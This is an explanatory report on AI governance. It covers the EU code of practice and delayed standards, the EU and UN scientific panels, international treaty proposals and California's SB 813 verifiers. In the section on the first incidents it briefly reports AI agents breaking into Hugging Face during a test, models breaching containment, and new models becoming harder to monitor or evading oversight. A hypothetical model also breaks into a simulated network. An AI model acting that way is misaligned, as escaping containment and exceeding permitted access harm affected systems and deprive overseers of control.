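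The chairs could also borrow from other industries. Commitment 8 of the code requires companies to assign four responsibilities for risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) traces these rules to practice in other safety-critical fields. But the commitment also asks for "appropriate" resources and a "healthy risk culture", and companies still needed help interpreting it more than a year after the chairs had finished. The Commission published the report, which includes a detailed checklist, to provide that help.

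Other disputes were political. The third draft made it optional for companies to assess discrimination and several other harms to fundamental rights. Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, left the process, and members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested to the Commission. Under the final code, companies must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also consider fundamental rights when they look for further risks. Authors and publishers had a similar fight with developers over copyright. The chairs had no special authority on such questions, but they were drafting the code and the deadline was close.

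The final code does not set an acceptable level of risk, which was the largest normative question. Each company writes, explains and applies its own criteria for accepting a risk, and the AI Office supervises. This avoided a fight over a common threshold and let companies decide first which risks are acceptable.

The Commission and the member states judged the code adequate on 1 August 2025, one day before the duties began. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. None of the main Chinese developers was on the first list of signatories. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show by other means that it does. Signing doesn't give a company a presumption of conformity, which only harmonised standards or common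 specifications can provide.

### Missed deadlines

| Deadline | Work or duty | Result |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Standards for high-risk systems | Missed |
| 2 May 2025 | Code of practice | Finished on 10 July 2025 |
| August 2025 | The same standards, after an extension | Missed |
| 2 August 2026 | Start of duties for most high-risk systems | Moved to 2 December 2027 |
| End of 2026 | Standards bodies' own new target | One standard in force by October 2026, the rest unfinished |
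| 2 August 2027 | Start of duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products | Moved to 2 August 2028 |

European Union legislators changed the two starting dates through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, and gave the missing standards as one reason.

The standards bodies had tried to speed up the drafting before that. In October 2025 their technical boards asked JTC 21 to form a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also agreed to skip the formal vote on a standard if the public enquiry went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls these measures exceptional and temporary.

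JTC 21 may have been slow rather than deadlocked. Adam Leon Smith, a standards specialist, blames the delay on the complexity of the work, a tight timetable, limited resources and the need for consensus in an unusually large and diverse committee. He adds that existing international work didn't cover some of the Act's requirements. These problems would slow even a committee whose members wanted to finish.

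The incentives changed, however. While the duties were due to start in August 2026 whether or not standards were ready, companies had a good reason to want a standard soon, because without one they could expect to face the duties with no presumption of conformity. That reason weakened once a postponement looked likely. The European Commission's original proposal for the Omnibus, from November 2025, would have weakened it further. The duties would have begun a set time after the Commission confirmed that standards or other support were ready, with the 2027 and 2028 dates as outer limits. Within those limits, each month of slow drafting could have given companies another month without the duties.

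The final regulation uses fixed dates, which is a better default. If JTC 21 is late again, companies will face the duties without all the standards, so they should want it to finish. But legislators have already moved the dates once, and a company that expects them to do so again has less to fear from late standards.

### Was the fallback ever a credible threat?

For high-risk standards, the threat that the Commission would impose common specifications was mostly not credible. After August 2025 the Commission could point to a missed deadline, which is one of the grounds in Article 41 for adopting them. It would still have had to argue that no standard was coming within a reasonable period, while CEN and CENELEC were promising to deliver by the end of 2026. The Commission didn't try. In February 2026 it told the Ombudsman that it was "not planning" common specifications, although it might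 issue guidance to fill the gaps and would reconsider if the finished standards turned out to be inadequate. MLex's *EU Commission not considering mandatory requirements despite AI standards delays* reports that officials gave EU lawmakers a similar answer. Anyone in JTC 21 who was content with delay could safely assume that the chance of an imposed rule was close to zero.

The Commission had practical reasons for the restraint. In February 2025, it needed about a dozen officials just to read and comment on all the drafts. Writing replacements would have taken far more people, and many of the experts it needed were probably already busy in JTC 21.

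The Commission's power to refuse approval is more credible, since it has shown with ISO/IEC 42001 that it will turn a standard down. In its February 2025 review, the Commission also found problems with the drafts' level of detail, scope and how they fitted together, and told the drafters what it expected. *European standardization in flux* argues that the EU has a range of robust formal and informal ways to influence standards bodies. These may well improve a standard, but refusing to approve one that is already late delays it further.

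The fallback for the code of practice was more credible. The duties for general-purpose models would begin on 2 August 2025 with or without a code, and the Commission publicly refused when dozens of European companies asked in July for a two-year pause in applying the Act. A company therefore had little to gain from stalling the code to escape the duties. The chairs finished the code ten weeks late, but three weeks before the duties began.

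The threat of common rules is probably not the only reason the code was finished sooner than the standards. The chairs could finish the code without anyone's consent, and a company that disliked the result could decline to sign, as Meta did. JTC 21, by contrast, had to reach consensus on a family of standards that would carry legal force. The AI Office also could not fine providers of general-purpose models until August 2026, so the companies had a year to adjust. Still, the two cases fit the earlier payoff example, in which delay helps whoever prefers the status quo. Providers of general-purpose models could not prolong the status quo by arguing about the code, while providers of high-risk systems got at least 12 more months of it.

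### Who writes the standards

Outsiders cannot easily find out who sits on JTC 21. The committee's online platform shows which national standards body appointed each expert but not who employs them. A code of conduct also limits what members can reveal, beyond the official minutes, about who said what. According to the AI Standards Hub, until the first drafts came out for comment, getting a clear picture of the work required insider access or piecing it together from fragments.

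The Commission has no official figures on the membership of JTC 21. It cites a questionnaire that the committee's own inclusiveness group launched in March 2025, in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. Corporate Europe Observatory says a few large companies dominate the committee.

The questionnaire is weak evidence against capture. The Commission gives no response rate, and an "independent" could be a consultant with corporate clients, which is why the campaigners want consultants to name their clients. A headcount also doesn't measure how much time people have. A large company can pay several employees to follow every draft, while an academic may have to fit the work around teaching.

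The EU funds some organisations to make standard-setting more balanced. In an average year it gives about €1.37 million to ANEC, which represents consumers; €833,000 to the environmental coalition ECOS; €366,000 to the European Trade Union Confederation; and €1.65 million to Small Business Standards. These sums cover all standards, not only those for AI. ANEC has experts in all of JTC 21's working groups, and the trade unions lead the inclusiveness group. Small Business Standards convenes the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, while ECOS mostly observes. The Commission concedes that such organisations still struggle with the length and cost of the process.

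Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission to impose rules like those for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission refused because such rules would exclude companies that provide AI systems, along with their expertise. It added that it is reasonable for companies to take part because they are the main users of standards. This is a sensible defence of including companies, but including them means that JTC 21 is not an independent expert panel. The EU does have an independent scientific panel, but it advises on general-purpose models and does not write these standards.

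The campaigners' complaint reached the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, in July 2025. It relied on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law and expected the Commission to monitor their development closely. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it found an overriding public interest in disclosing these standards. The Commission replied that a standard becomes part of EU law only when its reference appears in the Official Journal, and that the public therefore has no similar claim to drafts, agendas or minutes. Anjinho noted in a letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (April 2026), that the court had not decided whether the public interest extends to such documents.

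Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found no maladministration and concluded that the Commission gives standards a meaningful review before approving them. Anjinho also encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies to be more transparent. The decision does not establish whose arguments prevailed inside JTC 21, and the minutes that might help to show this are still not public.

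Companies also had privileged access to the people who drafted the code. The chairs held separate workshops for the providers of general-purpose models, and campaigners complained that this gave the largest developers more influence than other participants. The chairs needed to know what the developers could do in practice, and the final code kept provisions that some developers disliked. But nobody outside the workshops could check which changes came from technical advice and which from lobbying.

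Cofone thinks the larger problem is outside the committees. When a standard is late, providers must decide what the law means, and they write their interpretation into the documents that certify their systems. Courts and regulators may later judge the systems against those documents because nothing else is available. A company would then have captured the rule without winning a vote or lobbying an official. Cofone cites the Dutch tax authority as an example of what can happen without outside benchmarks. It used a risk-scoring algorithm and wrongly accused about 26,000 families of childcare benefit fraud.

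Cofone published this argument in June 2026, shortly before the Omnibus became law. The postponement weakens it a little, since companies do not have to certify most high-risk systems until December 2027 and JTC 21 may have finished by then. But in the meantime, companies are building systems and compliance departments around their own reading of the Act. They will have good reason to defend that reading in JTC 21, where, as Cofone notes, industry members already have an incentive to keep the standards loose.

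### The case for private standards

Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, accept that industry can capture standards bodies but still prefer them to traditional regulation. They call private standards a "second-best" solution. The ideal regulator would be expert, quick and democratically accountable, but these qualities conflict in practice because the people who know most about the technology often have interests that differ from the public's, while the public's representatives often lack technical knowledge. Mueller and Yoo therefore argue that it is unfair to reject standards for failing to match an ideal that no government meets either. They think standards bodies can draw on expertise close to the technology, adapt quickly and work across borders, and that good design and government support can limit capture.

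Mueller and Yoo make the right comparison. If the Commission wrote the standards itself, it would need the same expertise, and companies would lobby it instead. But the European record counts against their claim about speed. JTC 21 missed both deadlines, and legislators changed the law before a single AI standard was in force. Mueller and Yoo could fairly reply that they defend voluntary standards that compete in a market, whereas JTC 21 writes standards with legal effect, to a government's order and under its review. The legal effect makes the wording worth fighting over, and the review adds work.

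CEN-CENELEC defend their process by saying that JTC 21 has attracted the widest participation of any European work on AI standards, including small firms, academics and civil society. They add that the small drafting group only consolidates texts, which the working groups see before the public enquiry begins. This is a reasonable safeguard during drafting, but it does less for people who object later. If the enquiry goes well and the members skip the formal vote, JTC 21 will deal with any comments in the next version of the standard. A consumer group that finds a flaw during the enquiry may have to wait for that version while companies rely on the first.

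## Scientific panels on AI in the European Union and the United Nations

The committee that writes Europe's AI standards includes companies that will have to follow them. For general-purpose models, the EU also has a scientific panel of 60 experts who cannot work for AI developers. A warning from this panel can lead officials to investigate a model and eventually take it off the market. The United Nations has a panel of 40 experts who assess AI for the world's governments, but no authority can act on their findings against a company or a country.

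### Who sits on the European panel

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) set up the scientific panel and limited it to 60 members with renewable two-year terms. The Commission invited applications in June 2025 and announced the members a year later in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). It aims to appoint one to three nationals of each EU country and of Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. At least four-fifths of the members must come from these countries.

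Most of the 60 members work in universities, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel* page. Eleven are nationals of other countries, including Yoshua Bengio of Canada, who helped write the code of practice. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge as chair.

During their term, members may not be employed by an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. Past jobs don't automatically disqualify anyone. Applicants use the form in the European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) to declare any employment, consultancy, advisory posts and research funding from the previous five years, and any current investments. The Commission publishes these declarations. A researcher who left an AI company a month before applying could therefore join if they declared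 the job and the Commission still considered them impartial.

The members have less protection from the Commission. It selects them, appoints their chair, chooses who works on each task and can dismiss anyone who no longer meets the conditions. Commission staff run the panel's secretariat and must agree to the panel's rules of procedure. The Commission pays members only for tasks the AI Office has requested, so those who prepare a warning on their own initiative apparently do it unpaid. Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, appears on the list of members and is also the AI Office's Lead Scientific Adviser, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

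The Act does forbid members to take instructions from anyone, as *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) points out. Its publisher, the Future of Life Institute, campaigns on risks from advanced AI. Dependence on the Commission also matters less when the panel is examining a company, because the Commission does not sell AI models. It would matter more if members wanted to complain that the AI Office was ignoring a danger.

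### From an alert to an order

The panel can issue a formal warning, which the Act calls a qualified alert, if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. It can also issue one if a model appears to meet the Act's conditions for "systemic risk", which bring extra duties for the provider. Under Article 90, the alert must give a contact at the provider, the relevant facts and the panel's reasons.

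Suppose the model from the invented dispute at the start, which broke into a simulated network in nine of fifty attempts, is now on sale in Europe. Members of the panel hear about the result and are worried.

1. They draft an alert and put it to a vote. At least a simple majority of all members must support it, which means 31 votes on a full panel.
2. The AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to act. If it asks the panel for more information, the two weeks start only once the alert is complete. If it decides not to act, it closes the alert.
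3. If it does act, the Commission can require documents from the developer. The AI Office can then evaluate the model, after consulting a board of member states' representatives. The European Commission's *Article 92* page gives the details: the Commission can ask for access to the model, including its source code, and can appoint members of the panel to run the tests.
4. The Commission can ask the developer to comply with its legal duties, reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These powers are on the European Commission's *Article 93* page. If the developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the matter.
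5. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses. The maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026).

During proceedings, developers have the procedural rights in the EU's general rules on market surveillance, according to a recital on Springlex. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, in force since 10 August 2026, covers written replies to preliminary findings and access to the case file. A developer can then challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it. EU judges usually check a complex technical assessment for clear errors rather than redo it, so a case would probably depend more on the Commission's reasoning and procedure than on the panel's science.

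The panel can also request documents. The request must come from a rapporteur, the member the Commission has put in charge of a task, and needs the support of at least a third of the panel, or 20 members. The AI Office can refuse if it considers the request unnecessary or disproportionate. If it agrees, only the rapporteur and the contributors to the task see the documents. Members can start work on an alert without waiting for the Commission to appoint a rapporteur, but they may then have no way to request documents. They would have to use public evidence, such as an outside evaluator's report, to persuade 30 colleagues to support the alert.

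The voting rules could also make a large difference. The regulation lets the panel use a "silence procedure", which normally counts members as agreeing unless they object by a deadline. Collecting thirty-one votes would be much easier that way than at a meeting.

### Where the facts end

As with the standards and the code, nobody formally decides which questions are factual and which are about policy. The law assigns each step to somebody, and most steps involve both kinds of question.

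| Question | Who answers it | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| How often does the model break in? | Evaluators, possibly from the panel | Evidence |
| Is there reason to suspect a risk at EU level? | The panel | Evidence, and how much suspicion is enough |
| Should officials pursue the alert? | The AI Office | Evidence and priorities |
| Is the concern "serious and substantiated"? | The Commission | Evidence, and how bad the harm would be |
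| Is a restriction "necessary and appropriate"? | The Commission | Mostly a value judgement |

The panel therefore makes a judgement that mixes fact and policy before officials do. This is tolerable because an alert only starts an inquiry, and a mistaken alert harms the developer far less than a mistaken recall.

In the invented case, an evaluation could confirm the nine break-ins, but the Act doesn't say how many are too many. If the developer has signed the code of practice, the Commission may find it easier to show that the developer broke its own risk criteria than to defend a limit that the Commission set itself.

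Legislators set one threshold in advance. The Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of computing, to train it. An expert can check whether a model exceeds this threshold without deciding how much risk is acceptable. Exceeding it triggers extra duties, but the threshold is little help in deciding whether a particular model should stay on the market.

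Under Article 93, the Commission can ask for measures to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. Oddly, the article sets no such condition for the much harsher step of restricting or recalling the model. The Commission would presumably still need good evidence to defend a recall in court, but the article doesn't expressly require it to wait for the experts to finish.

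Inaction by the AI Office favours the developer, because an alert does not itself suspend sales. The two-week limit covers only the AI Office's first decision, and Articles 92 and 93 set no deadline for finishing an evaluation or ordering a measure. The regulation requires the AI Office to explain why it has refused a request for documents but not why it has closed an alert, so it could close an alert within two weeks without giving the panel a reason.

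### The first incidents

*EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission planned to rely on qualified alerts from the panel during the year between the start of developers' duties and the start of its own full enforcement powers. But the Commission didn't appoint the panel until June 2026, so the panel couldn't have issued any alerts in the first ten of those twelve months.

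In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By the end of the month, the European Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about hacking incidents involving their models, Foo reported for Reuters in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Commission's full powers under the AI Act began on 2 August. Their first known use came by early September, when the Commission asked several unnamed developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

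On 9 October, the AI Act scientific panel held a special meeting about models escaping their developers' control. It then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, officials asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed as a result. Uuk (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that officials also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

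The Commission's accounts of the panel's work up to 25 November 2026 mention no qualified alert. The panel may have issued one that wasn't published, since the regulation's publication requirement covers the panel's opinions and recommendations, except for confidential material, but doesn't mention alerts. It is more likely that the panel hasn't needed one, because the incidents were already in the news and the Commission was already asking questions, so an alert would have added little. The power to issue alerts will matter more when officials have missed a danger or would rather not deal with it.

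The Commission also gets technical advice from outside the panel. The Irish Times (2026) reported in March that the Commission had hired outside specialists, including METR, to help regulators spot signs that models might evade human oversight. Having several sources makes it harder for one group to control the evidence, but it also lets the Commission choose the advice it prefers if its advisers disagree.

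The incidents raised doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Under the amended text, published as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act applies to providers "placing on the market" general-purpose models. A developer could argue that a model still in testing is not on the market. This is a question of law, which neither evidence nor a view about acceptable risk can settle. The Court of Justice would have the last word, and it could rule against the Commission even if the panel were right about the danger.

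In an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, three campaign groups and several researchers asked the Commission to follow its requests for information with evaluations, removal from the market and fines. They also argued that the strictest duties in the Act depend on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU should build the capacity to check. This dependence is a weakness for the panel, because its experts need to test a model to find out whether a company's answers are incomplete, and only the Commission can obtain the access.

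### The United Nations panel and the Global Dialogue

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution that created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a separate Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Secretary-General proposed the panel's 40 members after an open call, and the Assembly appointed them. The panel first met on 3 March 2026.

The UN panel summarises existing research in an annual report on the impacts, risks and opportunities of AI. Between reports, it can also publish shorter briefs that go through less scientific checking. The panel's reports go to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and other participants discuss policy.

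The UN separates facts from policy more clearly than the EU does, because it assigns them to different bodies. Neither body can bind anyone. The panel's mandate is to review research, not to investigate companies, and the Dialogue is a forum for discussion. A government that dislikes a finding can ignore it without giving a reason. Deadlock is almost impossible because there is no decision to block, and each country keeps its own rules by default.

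The panel's influence therefore depends on whether governments trust it. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026), Tony Oweke, who formerly represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, distinguishes scientific credibility from political legitimacy. Credibility requires rigour and freedom from political pressure, while governments give legitimacy to bodies that respond to their priorities and represent different countries. Too much government involvement damages credibility, but a panel with no contact with governments may produce findings they cannot use.

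Older panels on climate change and biodiversity manage this tension by having governments help choose the questions, review drafts and approve the summaries for policymakers, while experts assess the evidence and write the reports. Governments find it harder to dismiss a summary they have approved. But the work is slow, with a full cycle taking six or seven years for the climate panel and about three for the biodiversity panel. Oweke adds that approval has become harder in the climate panel as the subject has become more political.

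The AI panel could not work that slowly, because AI changes too quickly. ChatGPT did not exist seven years before the panel first met. Annual reports are a reasonable solution, but they leave less time for review, and governments do not approve the conclusions and so do not commit themselves to them.

Governments disagreed about this independence when they negotiated the panel. Developing countries wanted a limited way to guide its administration and more say in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any arrangement that might let governments influence it. Both positions were reasonable, since a government with few AI researchers may doubt that the panel will study its problems without such guidance, but governments may also use their influence to try to soften unwelcome findings.

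Negotiators also wanted to protect the panel from the UN itself. Several UN agencies have overlapping mandates on AI and compete for shrinking donor funds, and Oweke says some give governments self-serving advice. Governments therefore limited the UN to administrative support and drew on staff from several agencies to avoid giving the job to the UN's digital technology office alone.

The resolution is vague because governments could not agree on detailed principles. It does not specify how the panel should adopt its rules of procedure. The climate and biodiversity panels each have a plenary of all member states that decides such rules, including those on conflicts of interest, but the AI panel had no equivalent body.

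### Ties to companies and their funders

Nearly all governments agreed that the UN panel should be independent of large technology companies. Yet Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies, and notes that some of these companies have been accused of suppressing their own staff's unfavourable research. The EU's rules would bar an employee of any AI provider. The UN's approach gives the panel people who know how companies build their models, which outsiders often struggle to learn. Four members out of forty cannot outvote the rest, but a well-informed minority can still influence a report on a technical subject.

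In September 2026, Ahmed (2026) reported in Byline Times that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies it had assessed. The report's headline was *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*.

A tie to a donor is weaker evidence of bias than a salary from a company. Someone can invest in an AI company and also fund research that criticises it, and the researchers may not share the donor's financial interests. But a researcher who expects to apply for another grant has a reason not to offend the donor. Readers of a report can judge how strong that reason was only if they know about the grant.

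The European panel could face the same complaint. Its rules bar members from working for AI providers or holding certain contracts with them, but not from taking grants from people who have invested in those providers. The application form asks about research support from companies and non-profit bodies with an interest in the panel's field, so members should disclose many such grants. Banning the grants might exclude a large share of the people who study the risks of advanced AI, because philanthropists pay for much of that work.

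A conflict of interest would damage the two panels differently. If the Commission restricted a model after an alert from the EU panel, the developer could cite a member's undeclared tie in court, but the Commission could defend the order with its own evaluation. The UN panel has no enforcement process behind it and can only persuade, so a conflict of interest would give governments that already dislike its findings an easy excuse to disregard them.

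### Proposals for binding international decisions

Some governments now want more than reports and discussion. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that leaders of 21 countries and the Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier models and a possible international oversight body. Uuk reports that the EU renewed its push for a global agreement after the American midterm elections in November. The open letter to EU leaders also backs a Canadian proposal for an international Technology Stability Board.

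The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that thinks superintelligent AI would probably cause human extinction, has proposed a much stricter plan. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop such AI from being built until it is safe. A technical body would coordinate restrictions and inspections. In a dispute over a violation, this body would compile the evidence and an Executive Council would decide. The two countries would be the council's first members, and others could join later.

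The treaty sets its main limits in advance, using the amount of computation in a training run:

- below 10²² operations, developers would need no approval;
- between 10²² and 10²⁴, they would need approval and monitoring;
- above 10²⁴, the treaty would prohibit training.

A model trained with 2 × 10²⁴ operations would therefore be illegal under the treaty, but in the EU it would fall well below the threshold at which a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities. Experts in both systems could agree on the measurement, but the legal consequences would differ because EU legislators and the treaty's drafters made different judgements about how much risk to tolerate. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much training produces dangerous abilities, and say they set the limits low because setting them too high could be catastrophic.

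The treaty would also restrict research that brings superintelligence closer, even if it used little computing power, and this part would be harder to apply. Inspectors can count chips and estimate the size of a training run, but deciding whether a new algorithm is a step towards superintelligence requires predicting the future of the field, on which honest experts could disagree.

The council has a more basic weakness. Its only members are the United States and China, so a majority requires both votes. Unless the rules stopped a country from voting on its own case, the council could not find either one in violation without that country's consent. Scher and colleagues chose a small council because it could respond quickly and reflected where power over AI lies. They also support independent intelligence gathering by both countries, so that neither has to rely on the technical body. If the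 council deadlocked, each government would still have its own evidence, but it would have to use sanctions or other pressure outside the council. They accept that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) proposes a global system centred on the UN and calls for binding international channels for settling disputes. It argues that AI risks cross borders and that countries struggle to control them alone. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh led the report for the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, and Ó hÉigeartaigh now chairs the EU's scientific panel.

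A UN-centred system would give smaller countries more of a voice than a council led by two powers, which should help its legitimacy. Its independence would need as much attention as that of the existing panels. The report's contributors include employees of Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and MiniMax, Chinese AI developers that such a system would have to oversee. Governments would also have to agree in advance to accept rulings they might dislike. The United States and China would give up the most, because their companies build most frontier models.

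## California's independent verification organisations

California plans to approve private verification organisations that AI developers can hire, whereas the EU and the UN choose their own experts. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the underlying law, SB 813, on 9 September 2026. Developers do not have to hire a verifier, and the law has no procedure for settling disputes over a verifier's findings.

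### What the law requires

The enacted text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) defines independent verification organisations as auditors that the state's Government Operations Agency has designated for their expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems and choosing how to measure them. By 1 January 2028, the agency must write application requirements, criteria for designation, and procedures for suspending or ending a designation. The law sets no date for designating the first organisation.

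The agency's criteria apply to the verifiers, not to AI systems. Each applicant proposes its own benchmarks, metrics and methods, and the agency decides whether the applicant is competent. Nobody has to say how much risk is acceptable. While writing the criteria, the agency must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The law has no conflict-of-interest rules for members of these groups.

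A developer gains little by hiring a verifier. The developer can tell customers that a state-designated organisation has assessed its model, but the agency must publish a statement that the state does not endorse any AI system. If someone sues over harm from the model, an audit that followed a standard "identified" under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group that opposed the bill, complained that the law doesn't define these standards and that courts might come to expect voluntary audits. The first complaint is fair, because the agency must consider existing standards when it writes its criteria, but the law doesn't specify which of them count in court.

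Developers may pay their own verifiers at "reasonable market rates", as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The agency must also consider whether a verifier is free of the developer's control and doesn't depend on it for operations or management. Until late August, the bill ruled out financial dependence as well. Legislators then removed that restriction and added the permission to take payment, though an Assembly analysis of the new version still said that verifiers had to be financially independent. Because there are few frontier developers, a verifier might earn half its income from one of them, which would give it a reason to keep that client happy even if no single fee depended on a result.

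The procedures for ending a designation must cover failure to follow appropriate standards, material misrepresentations, conflicts of interest, poor records, lapses in cybersecurity, and conduct that casts doubt on a verifier's integrity or competence. The law sets no expiry date for designations. Each year, verifiers must tell the agency and the legislature about their methods and any relevant changes in their funding or governance, but they don't have to report their findings.

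### The registry of auditors

Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, on the same day. It creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). A 2025 version, analysed in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), would have enrolled auditors through the Government Operations Agency and set minimum standards for any AI audit that state law required.

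An ordinary audit under SB 813 checks whether a company has the internal controls it needs to comply with state law. A verifier also has the expertise to assess the risks of the AI system itself. A company could pass the audit by following all its procedures even if a verifier found its model dangerous.

SB 813 requires a verifier to be an AI auditor, which it defines as someone who audits internal controls. But under another clause, a verifier does not have to audit legal compliance to register. An organisation that only tests models may therefore need the agency to say whether it qualifies.

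Neither kind of check is compulsory under SB 813. Illinois, however, enacted a law in July 2026 that requires annual independent audits of major frontier developers.

### From Ball's proposal to the final law

The policy writer Dean Ball set out a similar idea in 2025 in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. A government commission would license several private bodies, each with its own safety standards, and developers could choose whether to join one. Each body would audit its member developers every year. In return, members would be protected from tort claims (lawsuits over injury or damage) when other people misused their models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

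Ball took much of this from work on "regulatory markets" by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In these markets, licensed private regulators compete for clients. Ball defends the legal protection by comparing AI to the telephone network, arguing that victims of phone fraud can't sue the phone company. The protection would prevent people harmed by a misused model from recovering damages from its developer.

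Ball was a fellow at Fathom, the organisation that sponsored SB 813. According to a Senate analysis from April 2025, Fathom hoped to become one of the approved private bodies. It therefore had a stake in the early versions of the bill, which gave developers a strong legal incentive to hire such bodies. Legislators later removed that incentive.

| Version | Who approves the private bodies | Who sets safety standards | What a developer gains in court |
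|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Attorney General | Each private body | A defence against injury and damage claims |
| May 2025 | Attorney General | Each private body | A presumption of reasonable care, which evidence can overcome |
| January 2026 | A new state commission | Each private body | Nothing |
| July 2026 | A state agency, using a commission's criteria | The commission | Evidence that a court can consider |
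| Enacted law | Government Operations Agency | Nobody in particular | Evidence that a court can consider |

The March 2025 version protected developers more than Ball had proposed. Its protection covered any injury or property damage that a certified model caused, whether or not a user had misused the model, except in cases of intentional misconduct. Ball had accepted that lawmakers might prefer a presumption of reasonable care, but warned that some companies might then decline to take part. By his reasoning, the final law should attract even fewer companies.

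The bill also changed who would decide how much risk is acceptable. Under the January 2026 version, each private body would have proposed its own definition of acceptable risk. The commission could not have modified the definition, but it could have refused to designate the body. Under the July version, a commission of seven people, two of them from AI businesses, would have written standards that covered whether a system's risk was appropriate for its purpose. The Assembly Appropriations Committee estimated that this would probably cost tens of millions of dollars, and the California Chamber of Commerce argued that seven people couldn't know enough to set standards for every industry. Legislators dropped the commission in late August, days before the final votes, and did not give the decision to anyone else. LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) records six votes against the final bill in the Assembly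 and none in the Senate.

### A developer disagrees with its verifier

Suppose the developer in the hypothetical dispute at the start hires a designated verifier. The verifier counts nine break-ins in fifty attempts and concludes that the model is too dangerous to release. The developer counts two and thinks the verifier gave the model unrealistic tools.

SB 813 gives the verifier no right to see the developer's logs, so it depends on whatever access it negotiated in its contract. Kalkar and colleagues would send a dispute over access to an arbitrator and a disputed finding to a panel of other verifiers. SB 813 provides for neither, and it doesn't require the agency to compare the logs or run the test again.

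The developer can complain to the agency that the verifier is incompetent, and the agency can suspend the verifier's designation if it agrees. But the agency would be judging the verifier's conduct, and a competent verifier can still be wrong about a particular model. The law also does not specify what happens to a verifier's earlier reports if it loses its designation, or how the verifier could appeal.

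Meanwhile, the developer can release the model without the verifier's approval, and SB 813 doesn't require anyone to publish the report or send it to the state. Other laws may still apply, such as California's 2025 law on frontier AI, which requires the largest developers to publish and follow their own safety framework. But if the framework doesn't rule out releasing a model that succeeds in nine attempts out of fifty, the verifier's finding alone would not stop the release.

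A court might examine the dispute if the model later harmed someone. The injured person's lawyers could try to obtain the report and use it to show that the developer knew about the danger. That possibility gives developers a reason to take an unfavourable report seriously, but also to avoid commissioning any report.

The procedure can't deadlock over the release, because the verifier can't block it. In terms of the earlier payoff example, the company keeps the status quo it prefers unless another law or fear of lawsuits changes its mind.

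### Two verifiers disagree

Suppose the developer hires a second designated verifier, which gives the model fewer tools, counts two break-ins and calls the risk low. Both verifiers described their methods when they applied, and the agency approved both.

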